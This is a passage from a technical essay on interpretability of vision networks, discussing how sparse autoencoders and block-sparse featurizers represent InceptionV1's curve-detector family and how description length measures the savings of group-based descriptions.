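which is 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. A real encoder only approximates the best strengths, but the trend is the same. Each new direction saves something, and each saves less than the one before.

### What tiling does to the feature count

An SAE has a limited number of directions, so those that tile a circle aren't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ directions among the features in the data so as to minimize

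$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of directions it gets and $L_i$ is the resulting loss when it occurs. A simple on-off feature has a loss of 1 with no direction and a loss of $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty, with one. A second direction gains nothing. If every feature were like this, an SAE with $N$ directions would find the $N$ most common features, and counting directions would count features.

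A circle behaves differently because it always benefits from another direction. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula above gives a saving per occurrence of about 0.0012 for a ninth circle direction and 0.9 for the first direction of a new on-off feature. The ninth direction is therefore the better choice if the circle feature is more than about 740 times as common as the new feature. Curves could be common enough for this. The curve neuron 3b:379 alone fires in about 11% of cases, so by this reckoning a ninth curve direction would take priority over any new on-off feature that occurs less than once in about 7,000 cases.

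The size of a dictionary can overstate the number of features by much more when the dictionary is big. In one simulation, any number of directions could tile the most common feature, and all the other features were on-off. An SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, so its size overstated the count by a factor of more than 30.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in practice, and one of their experiments suggests that it may not. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, tiling stopped at about two directions per dimension, one positive and one negative, which makes four for a circle. This version of the experiment is probably more realistic, because curves in photographs also vary in strength, from faint to bold. But the curve family in InceptionV1 seems to occupy more than two dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues say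 they are unsure how an SAE would treat a feature that ripples through many extra dimensions.

In an SAE with 7,680 directions trained on the whole of 3b, a meaningful fraction of the directions were nearly parallel to their closest neighbour. Either tiling or duplication would produce this result. Two identical directions that share an activation's strength incur no larger a sparsity penalty than one direction that carries all of it, so the penalty does little to prevent duplicates.

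The sparsity setting also affects how an SAE divides a continuous feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built artificial data from known curves and surfaces, with four present in each example. SAEs captured each one with a compact group of directions only when about four directions could be active at once. SAEs limited to fewer used the same directions for unrelated shapes, while in those allowed many more, redundant directions fired together and lost their specificity, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the shape of a continuous feature, however the SAE divides it. The division does affect whether a person can recognize the shape from the pieces.

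### A subspace as the unit

*Structuring Sparsity* replaces the single direction with a block, which is a small set of directions that the tool switches on or off together. The block spans a subspace, such as a plane, and a feature can move around inside it. In the version used on InceptionV1, the directions in a block are perpendicular to one another. If they are the rows of a matrix $D_g$, the code for block $g$ and the reconstruction of the activation vector $x$ are

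$$z_g=\gamma\,xD_g^{\top},\qquad \hat x=\sum_{g\ \text{selected}}z_gD_g,$$

where $\gamma$ is a single learned scale. The tool computes a code for every block and keeps the $k$ longest. It has no ReLU, so the numbers in a code can be negative. This is a block-sparse featurizer, because it limits the number of active blocks but not the activity within each one.

The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the feature, and its direction within the subspace gives the version of the feature. Suppose a curve block had two dimensions. The code (0.87, 0.50) has length 1 and an angle of 30 degrees, which might stand for an arc that bulges in a certain direction. The code (1.73, 1.00) has the same angle and twice the length, so it stands for the same arc at twice the strength. The code (−0.87, −0.50) has length 1 but points in the opposite direction. An SAE would need a separate direction for this third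 code, because SAE feature strengths can't be negative.

The axes of a block are arbitrary, because rotating the directions in $D_g$ within the subspace and rotating the code with them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The researchers therefore choose the axes afterwards, picking those along which the block's contributions vary most.

The first test of the method used artificial data built from line segments, circles, spheres and other known shapes. On average, the best-matching block accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an SAE that could use as many directions as the shape required. The data were sums of exactly the kind of feature the method assumes, so the results show that the method works under that assumption but leave open whether InceptionV1 satisfies it.

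*Structuring Sparsity* then describes a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks, trained on InceptionV1. One block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. The paper concludes that an SAE's many separate curve features are "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network".

### One, two and three windings

As a drawn curve rotates through a full turn, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ moves along a closed path and returns to its start. Any such path is a sum of circular motions, or harmonics:

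$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

For each whole number $\omega$, the vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span a plane. When the curve rotates through one full turn, the path's component in that plane circles the centre $\omega$ times. The table gives the angle reached in each of the first three planes.

| Orientation of the drawn curve | Plane 1: one winding | Plane 2: two windings | Plane 3: three windings |
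|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 60° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
| 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 240° | 240° | 120° | 0° |

The first plane gives every orientation its own position, so it would be enough to identify the curve. Curves that bulge in opposite directions share a position in the second plane, and curves 120 degrees apart share one in the third. Neither the second nor the third plane can identify an orientation by itself, but both help to separate similar orientations. Two curves 20 degrees apart in orientation are 20 degrees apart in the first plane, 40 in the second and 60 in the third.

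The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Stopping at three is somewhat arbitrary, because the fourth accounts for another 7%.

### Whether any periodic family would pass

A sum of enough harmonics can describe any closed path, so *Structuring Sparsity* includes a baseline to check that the higher harmonics are real. The researchers kept the first harmonic of the network's response to the curves and replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, drawn independently for each of 1,800 angles. They then passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics of the output each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than for the real curves. Because the block was active at every angle, its output depended linearly on its input, so it could not have created the harmonics, and they must come from the network.

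This rules out noise, but the test is easy to pass. The angles are 0.2 degrees apart, so noise that jumps at every step spreads its energy thinly over hundreds of harmonics, whereas a response that changes fairly smoothly as the curve turns has most of its energy in the first few. The baseline therefore can't distinguish one continuous feature from a family of ordinary curve detectors, each with its own bell-shaped tuning curve.

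If each neuron in such a family has a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of $s$ radians, the variance in harmonic $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-s^2\omega^2}$. Changing a neuron's preferred orientation shifts its curve without affecting these proportions, so they don't depend on the number of neurons or their spacing. The last two rows of the table are for idealized neurons of this kind.

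| Share of variance (%) | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Network's response before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Baseline with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Separate neurons, standard deviation 20° | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |
| Separate neurons, standard deviation 25° | 54.0 | 30.5 | 11.8 | 3.1 |

Separate neurons with a standard deviation of 20 degrees come close to the network's actual response. They match the block less well because no single bell curve produces such a small second harmonic with such large third and fourth harmonics. Still, we would expect discrete detectors to produce substantial second and third harmonics, so finding them is not evidence for a continuous feature.

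A 16-dimensional block is also large enough to represent such a family. Each harmonic takes two dimensions, and the first five harmonics hold 99% of the variance for the 20-degree neurons, so ten dimensions would be enough for any number of neurons. The same is true of any other periodic family that varies as smoothly, such as hues or line orientations.

Training doesn't always put a whole family in one block, even when the block is large enough to hold it, so it is a real finding that this happened with curves. But the featurizer encourages this result because its limit on activity applies to blocks, and using one block for every curve leaves more room under the limit for other features. An SAE's penalty encourages tiling, where many features each cover part of the family, for a similar reason. If the many curve features are an artifact of the SAE, the single feature could equally be an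 artifact of the block. A stronger test would be to train the same featurizer on simulated activations from detectors that are separate by construction and check whether they also end up in one block.

### The claim about 180 degrees

Some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360, an older observation that *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) attributes to Olah and colleagues. According to the paper, these neurons repeat sooner because they respond to the second harmonic.

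The attribution seems mistaken. Olah and colleagues say that some rotated families repeat after 180 degrees, but they appear to mean edge and line detectors. They explain the repetition by symmetry under a half turn, which an arc lacks.

The explanation might better fit the smaller curve detectors in earlier layers, which also respond weakly to the opposite curve. That response would add to the second harmonic. A neuron that responded only to the second harmonic would respond equally to opposite curves, much as a line detector does. However, a second harmonic doesn't require any neuron to respond at both orientations. The idealized neurons above each have a single peak, and their second harmonic is larger than the block's.

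### The case for separate neurons

The network computes with neurons, whatever tool a researcher uses to describe them. ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, and the next layer has a separate weight for each neuron's output. The circuit from small curve detectors to large ones works this way, as does the hand-written version in *Curve Circuits*.

The weights alone don't settle whether there are many curve detectors or one continuous curve feature, because any weighted sum of neurons can be rewritten, without changing the result, as a weighted sum of the block's coordinates plus a remainder outside the block. ReLU makes individual neurons special. By the earlier result on permutations, a finite set of oriented neurons can follow only a finite set of rotations exactly, so a ReLU layer can't represent a perfect continuous circle of orientations.

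ReLU can also create higher harmonics. Suppose the input to a curve neuron is $\cos(\theta-\theta_k)-0.5$, where $\theta_k$ is its preferred orientation. This contains only a constant and a first harmonic. ReLU removes everything more than 60 degrees from the peak, and the variance of the output is 61% first harmonic, 30% second and 8% third. At least some of the block's extra windings could therefore be side effects of thresholds in individual neurons, with no separate role in representing curves.

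Discrete neurons can still represent a continuous quantity. In the earlier made-up example of two neurons that prefer 0 and 60 degrees, a curve at 25 degrees gives responses of 0.46 and 0.22, so a later layer could work out the orientation from their ratio even though neither neuron prefers it. *Curve Detectors* found gradual, overlapping tuning like this in the real neurons. The ten neurons may therefore be uneven samples of one variable that they jointly represent, in which case their number is a fact about how the network is built.

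A single block can hide the unevenness, though. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that the curve block is active at every orientation, but "active" means only that its code was among the longest, so the code's length could still vary with orientation. A weaker response in a gap between neurons would still count as active.

An intervention would be more informative than further description. One could take a photograph of a curve, replace the block's contribution with the one for another orientation, and check whether neurons in the next layer respond as if the curve had turned. Orientations in the gaps would be the best ones to try. *Structuring Sparsity* reports such an experiment only for SDXL, an image generator, where holding a "pretzel" block at different positions during part of generation produced different kinds of pretzel. Its InceptionV1 results are purely descriptive, so they don't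 show that later layers use the continuous curve feature as a unit.

### When blocks split

Two follow-up studies from later in 2026 found that a block doesn't always hold a whole feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used artificial data with 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes. It trained the same version of the featurizer that *Structuring Sparsity* had used for curves, with three dimensions per block, which was enough for any shape in the data. On average, the best-matching block accounted for 77% of the variation in a shape, compared with 36% for an SAE of the same size. Sorting the SAE's directions into groups after training raised its figure to as much as 65%, but only 59% when some shapes tended to appear together, while the blocks stayed at 77%.

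Some shapes split between two blocks, however, and which ones split varied between training runs. Each shape ended up in a single block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting, even when it matched the number of shapes. Allowing eight active blocks for four shapes made every shape split.

When two blocks split a shape, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. For curves, one block might contain the first harmonic and another the second and third. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule that stops two overlapping blocks from being active together and eventually gives the feature to one of them. The fraction of shapes recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

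The researchers also saw splitting in real networks. In DINOv3 and CLIP, two modern vision models, most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. *Structuring Sparsity* shows one curve block but doesn't report how often repeated training would produce the same result, and we can't tell from a single run whether one block is the usual outcome for curves.

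Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, also start from the point that grouping directions doesn't by itself gather a concept into one group. They used outlines of objects in photographs to guide training on DINOv3. A language model then judged that pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same group shared a specific meaning in 93% of cases, compared with 68% for a block-sparse featurizer trained with the same object labels but without the new method's starting directions and adaptive weighting. There were only 75 of these groups, and they concern objects such as baseball gloves, so the percentages are weak evidence about early vision. But the comparison shows that what a group contains depends on how training starts and what it rewards, as well as on the network. Neither follow-up study tested the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

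## How much a group description shortens the account

We can describe ten curve detectors individually, or describe one and give a rule for rotating it to produce the others. The second description looks shorter, but it leaves out any differences between the actual detectors and exact rotated copies. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something to a given accuracy, allows a fair comparison because it includes the bits needed to correct for those differences.

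### The cost of a list and the cost of a family

If one template takes $T$ bits, a list of $n$ unrelated features costs $nT$. A group description costs

$$L=T+L_G+n\,(P+cT),$$

where $L_G$ is the cost of stating the group, $P$ is the cost of one feature's position within it (such as an angle), and $c$ is the average size of a correction as a fraction of a template.

Most of the curve detectors in 3b belong to a branch with 5 by 5 filters. Szegedy and colleagues gave that branch a bottleneck of 32 channels, so each neuron has $5\times5\times32=800$ weights of its own. At 8 bits per weight, one template takes 6,400 bits and a list of ten detectors takes 64,000. A group description needs one template plus, say, 100 bits for the rotation group and 8 bits for each angle, which specifies angles in steps of 1.4 degrees. None of the ten exactly matches the idealized template, so each also needs a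 correction.

| Size of each correction | Total (bits) | Compared with the list | Match needed at 8 bits per weight | Match needed at 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a template | 12,980 | 20% | 99.995% | 92% |
| 50% | 38,580 | 60% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 64,180 | 100.3% | 67% | 24% |

The group description is no longer shorter once the corrections reach 89.7% of a template. If we ignore the small amount of description needed for the group and the angles, the break-even point is $c=1-1/n$, which is 90% for a family of ten and 50% for a pair. The group description is also always more than $c$ times as long as the list, so even a very large family can't be described in a tenth of the length unless its corrections average less than 10% of a template.

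The last two columns show how closely a rotated template must match a neuron's weights for the correction to be that small. They use a standard result from information theory, that stating a normally distributed quantity of variance $\sigma^2$ with a mean squared error of $\delta$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits. If the template accounts for a share $R^2$ of the variance in the weights, the correction covers only the rest, which saves $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$ bits per weight. A template that accounts for 90% of the variance saves 1.66 bits per weight, which is most of a 2-bit description but only about a fifth of an 8-bit one.

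How much a group description saves depends on how much detail we want. A rough account of the ten detectors could be several times shorter than a list, even if they are poor copies of one another, while an account precise enough to rebuild the neurons might save very little. Olah and colleagues describe the match as approximate but give no figure for how close it is.

Convolution is the ideal case because the copies need no corrections. Each of the 64 filters in conv2d0 applies at 12,544 positions, and one template describes all its copies. Olah and colleagues count this among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who must deal with tens of thousands of shifted copies of a feature. They hope that building in further symmetries could make early vision simpler by another order of magnitude. In such a network $c$ would be zero by design, but in InceptionV1 it depends on what training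 produced.

The group takes little space to describe when it acts on pixels, because "rotate by 36 degrees" is a short instruction. A learned matrix takes much more. The rotation matrix of an equivariant sparse autoencoder (SAE) for 3b would have 480 by 480 entries, as many numbers as 480 dictionary directions. If each family of ten saves nine directions, the matrix shortens the account only when there are at least 54 families.

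### One Gabor filter for a whole dictionary

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, took this idea to its limit by using a single template. Their model learns one filter and makes every dictionary entry by stretching it horizontally and vertically, rotating it, and shifting it in two directions, so each entry needs five numbers. For 1,000 entries on images of 32 by 32 pixels, listing every pixel value would take 1,024,000 numbers, compared with 6,024 for the template and the five numbers per entry. The filter started out random and became a Gabor-like edge detector.

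Dictionaries of 500 to 4,000 entries were trained on 5,000 small photographs, then used to rebuild new photographs from only the largest coefficients. The single-filter model often needed half as many coefficients as ordinary sparse coding for the same error. Its 500-entry dictionary took about ten minutes to learn, while the ordinary dictionaries took a few hours. One hundred photographs were more than enough to learn the filter.

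Part of this advantage comes from the shortage of training data. Many entries in the larger ordinary dictionaries were copies of whole training photographs, and Bergstra and colleagues note that the original sparse-coding work used tens of thousands of images. Their experiment shows that one template is much easier to learn from a few photographs, but not that it describes photographs better than a well-trained dictionary would.

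The model is also less flexible. The researchers chose the five transformations in advance and drew each entry's position, size and angle at random instead of fitting them. They suspect these draws followed the wrong distribution, which would explain why their largest dictionaries did relatively poorly when only a few coefficients were allowed.

Gklezakos and Rao (2017), in *Transformational Sparse Coding*, allowed more than one template. Each template has a fixed number of copies, and six numbers describe how each copy is shifted, rotated, stretched or sheared. For $V$ templates with $b$ copies each, on patches of $p$ pixels, the number of free parameters is

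$$V\,(p-1+6b),$$

compared with $Vb\,(p-1)$ for an ordinary dictionary. This is the cost formula for a family without its corrections, counted in parameters instead of bits. The results below are for patches of 10 by 10 pixels.

| Templates × copies | Parameters | Parameters, ordinary dictionary | Error | Error, ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 483 | 6,336 | 2.13 | 1.71 |
| 8 × 8 | 1,176 | 6,336 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
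| 16 × 16 | 3,120 | 25,344 | 1.66 | 1.56 |

(The first count comes from the formula. Gklezakos and Rao print 447, which would fit patches of 8 by 8 pixels.)

With a single template, the error was 25% higher than for an ordinary dictionary with the same number of features. It was 10% higher with eight templates and 6% higher with sixteen. These gaps come from leaving out the corrections. The shorter dictionaries also used about one more active feature per patch, so the description of each image grew and offset part of the reduction in dictionary length. But the 256 features built from 16 templates had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 64 features, with half as many parameters. A few templates with many copies seem to give a better balance of error and length than either one template or none.

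Later work also learned the transformations. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2020) describes a model that adds just two transformation parameters per image to sparse coding. On handwritten digits, ordinary sparse coding needed separate templates for a slanted 1 and an upright 1, and its reconstructions were blurrier than this model's.

### Counting the bits in an activation

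The dictionary is only part of a description of a network's activations. We write the dictionary once, but each new image makes the description longer because we must also state which features are active and how strongly.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way of sending activations in two parts, the strengths of the active features and a decoder that turns them back into activations. The description length includes both, but the decoder is sent only once, so with enough data the feature strengths make up nearly all of it. If $L_0$ of $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, one activation vector takes at most about $L_0(B+\log_2 D)$ bits. For one SAE trained on the language model GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision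 would take 5,376 bits, though the SAE's version loses 7% of the variance.

Using fewer active features doesn't always shorten the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The SAEs that gave the shortest descriptions had features that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with fewer active features needed larger dictionaries, and their features resembled whole digits, while SAEs with more active features broke the digits into small fragments.

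We can use the same criterion to decide whether a combination of features should have its own entry, as with the double-curve feature that Gorton's SAE kept. Suppose a left curve and a right curve each occur in 10% of cases. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of cases, and stating which of the two are present takes 0.938 bits on average. Adding an entry for the pair raises this average to 0.954 bits, even though fewer features are active. If the curves instead occur together in 5% of cases, the extra entry lowers the average to 0.859 bits.

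### Blocks on DINOv3

*Structuring Sparsity* applies this accounting to its blocks. The length has four terms:

- **Support:** which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, at a cost of $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits.
- **Code:** the coordinates inside each active block.
- **Residual:** whatever it takes to correct the reconstruction to the accepted error.
- **Dictionary:** the directions themselves, with the cost divided among all the activation vectors that use them.

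To decide how much error to accept, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured the performance of simple readouts trained on the original activations. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounding removed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation required an error of about 10% or less. The main results use the 20% level.

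The support term gives blocks their main advantage. Take a dictionary of 1,000 blocks with four dimensions each, 10 of them active. An SAE with the same number of directions has 4,000, and 40 of them are active. The costs of stating which ones are active are

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{10}\approx78\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\binom{4000}{40}\approx319\text{ bits}.$$

Both codes also have to send 40 coordinates, so the block code saves 241 bits.

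This saving requires the directions in a block to be useful together. Suppose each block contains four unrelated features, only one of which is present at a time. An SAE then uses 98 bits to specify which 10 of 4,000 directions are active and 30 bits for their strengths, at 3 bits each, for a total of 128 bits. The block code still has to specify 40 coordinates, so it uses 198 bits.

In the experiments, blocks of more than one dimension usually gave shorter descriptions than single directions. For the version of the featurizer with perpendicular directions, the best size was two to four dimensions, and it shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew. For the version with unconstrained directions, the best size was one to three, so the advantage is less clear, since a block of one dimension is just an SAE direction. *Structuring Sparsity* acknowledges that the minima in description length are shallow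 and the tested sizes widely spaced, so the general trend is more reliable than any particular size.

The comparison also keeps the number of blocks fixed, so a code with four-dimensional blocks has four times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The dictionary term includes the extra directions, but they add little length per activation vector when many vectors share the dictionary.

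A second measurement gave a similar number. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about three. Stable rank gives little weight to dimensions with low variance, so the curve block in InceptionV1 would also score between two and four, even though its first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions. "Two to four" therefore better describes the number of dimensions that carry most of the variation than the total number in use.

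### A subspace without a rule

A block shortens the description of activations but barely shortens that of the features. DINOv3's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so specifying a four-dimensional subspace takes $4\times764=3{,}056$ numbers, compared with $4\times767=3{,}068$ for four separate directions of unit length. A group description would replace most of those directions with one template and a rule.

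The subspace also doesn't determine which of its points correspond to real features. If all the responses to a curve lie in a plane, they might form a circle, an arc or a filled disc. With a group action, you can calculate the response at any orientation from the response at one. For the curve block, the windings supply such a rule, but the block alone doesn't contain it. The researchers could work it out only because they had drawn the curves and knew their orientations.

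The experiments with the image generator SDXL had the same gap. To move through a block in a controlled way, the researchers had to fit a separate grid to the observed activations. Setting the block to successive points on the grid gradually changed the generated hats and cups of coffee, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The grid therefore maps the feature but provides no simple rule for changing it, such as "rotate by 36 degrees".

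A subspace needs no transformation rule, which is useful because many features don't have one. *Structuring Sparsity* reports one DINOv3 block that tracks how brightly the sun lights an object and another that tracks the object's shadow. The researchers found them by rendering twelve three-dimensional models with the sun in different positions. A group would be hard to define here because no simple operation on pixels relights an arbitrary photograph, but a subspace can still collect the variations.

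### Formula, phrase or picture

A group description can reduce ten unnamed features to one, but that one still needs a name. Olah and colleagues compare a family of features to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program. A programmer who recognizes the copies still has to understand the function, but only once.

A Gabor filter is defined by a formula. *A sparse code increases the speed and efficiency of neuro-dynamic programming* (2020) specifies each filter with seven numbers, two of which give its position. Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so the other five numbers can replace the 147 weights of a filter in conv2d0, apart from colour and the correction. With the formula, anyone can calculate the filter's response to any image. The numbers include orientation and size, so the formula describes the whole family as well as the template.

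The name "high-low frequency detector" describes how the feature is built. Someone who knows what spatial frequency means can use it to draw a suitable test image and predict which photographs will excite the neuron. The name doesn't specify which frequencies count as high or how sharply the response falls as the boundary between high and low frequencies rotates.

The factorized weights contain those details and also show where the saving comes from. If all fifteen detectors have 3 by 3 filters over the 192 neurons of conv2d2, a full list contains 25,920 weights. Using two shared frequency factors, plus 18 numbers for each detector, reduces the total to 654 numbers. Replacing the separate spatial maps with one rotated map and fifteen angles reduces it to 417. Most of the shortening therefore comes from the shared factors rather than the rotation, though neither count includes corrections.

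The explanation of divot and oriented fur detectors relies mostly on pictures. The short descriptions that Olah and colleagues give are hard to apply without an example. A reader can't tell from them how sharp a protruding curve must be, or whether parted grass would count as fur. A feature visualization quickly answers some of these questions, but the viewer has to guess which parts of the picture matter.

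| Template | Name | What a reader can do with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filter | formula | calculate the response to any image | how far the trained filter departs from the formula |
| High-low frequency detector | phrase | construct test images and predict roughly which will work | exact frequencies and tuning |
| Divot or fur detector | picture, with a short gloss | recognize similar examples | which properties of the picture matter |

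A short name can understate how much information a description requires. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an SAE's dictionary to the compiler that a recipient needs to run a program's source code. A word likewise works only if the reader already knows what it means. "Curve" can describe a neuron in 40 bits because people already know the concept. The length of a new technical term must include its definition, but one definition can serve a whole family of features, or several networks with the same family.

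### Limits of the saving

The formula does not count the work of finding the families and choosing their transformations, so a short description may have taken much effort to discover.

A group description can shorten the account of a network's filters, but it may also drop something the network uses. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced 6,624 spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which have 49 weights each, or 324,576 in total. Describing each filter with two numbers and a three-bit label for one of the eight shapes that Babaiee and colleagues found is about 20 times shorter, at 8 bits per number. But without corrections, the idealized shapes lower the trained network's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Retraining around those shapes recovers nearly all of the loss, but it doesn't explain the original network.

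Using a rotation group could shorten this list of templates a little further. The four off-centre filters are roughly one shape facing up, down, left and right, and the two centred derivatives are roughly a quarter turn apart. The list would then need four templates instead of eight, but this would remove only 196 of the more than 13,000 numbers in the description, because the templates are already a small part of it.

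Olah and colleagues also found fewer rotated copies in InceptionV1's middle layers than in its early ones, along with many left-right pairs. Treating two features as a pair can at best halve their description, and it saves nothing if the corrections exceed half a template. The right amount of symmetry may therefore differ between layers. *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) describes a method that chooses this amount from the training data by weighing fit against complexity. On image classification, the method learned convolutional structure in the early layers, but that structure involves shifts, not rotations.

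Simple spatial filters persist in deep layers. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters of depthwise networks remain general at every depth, and that filters frozen after training on one dataset work well on others. But each of these filters only describes how one channel combines neighbouring positions. Deep neurons can use the same simple filters to detect dog heads or car wheels, so a network with few kinds of filters can still have many kinds of features.
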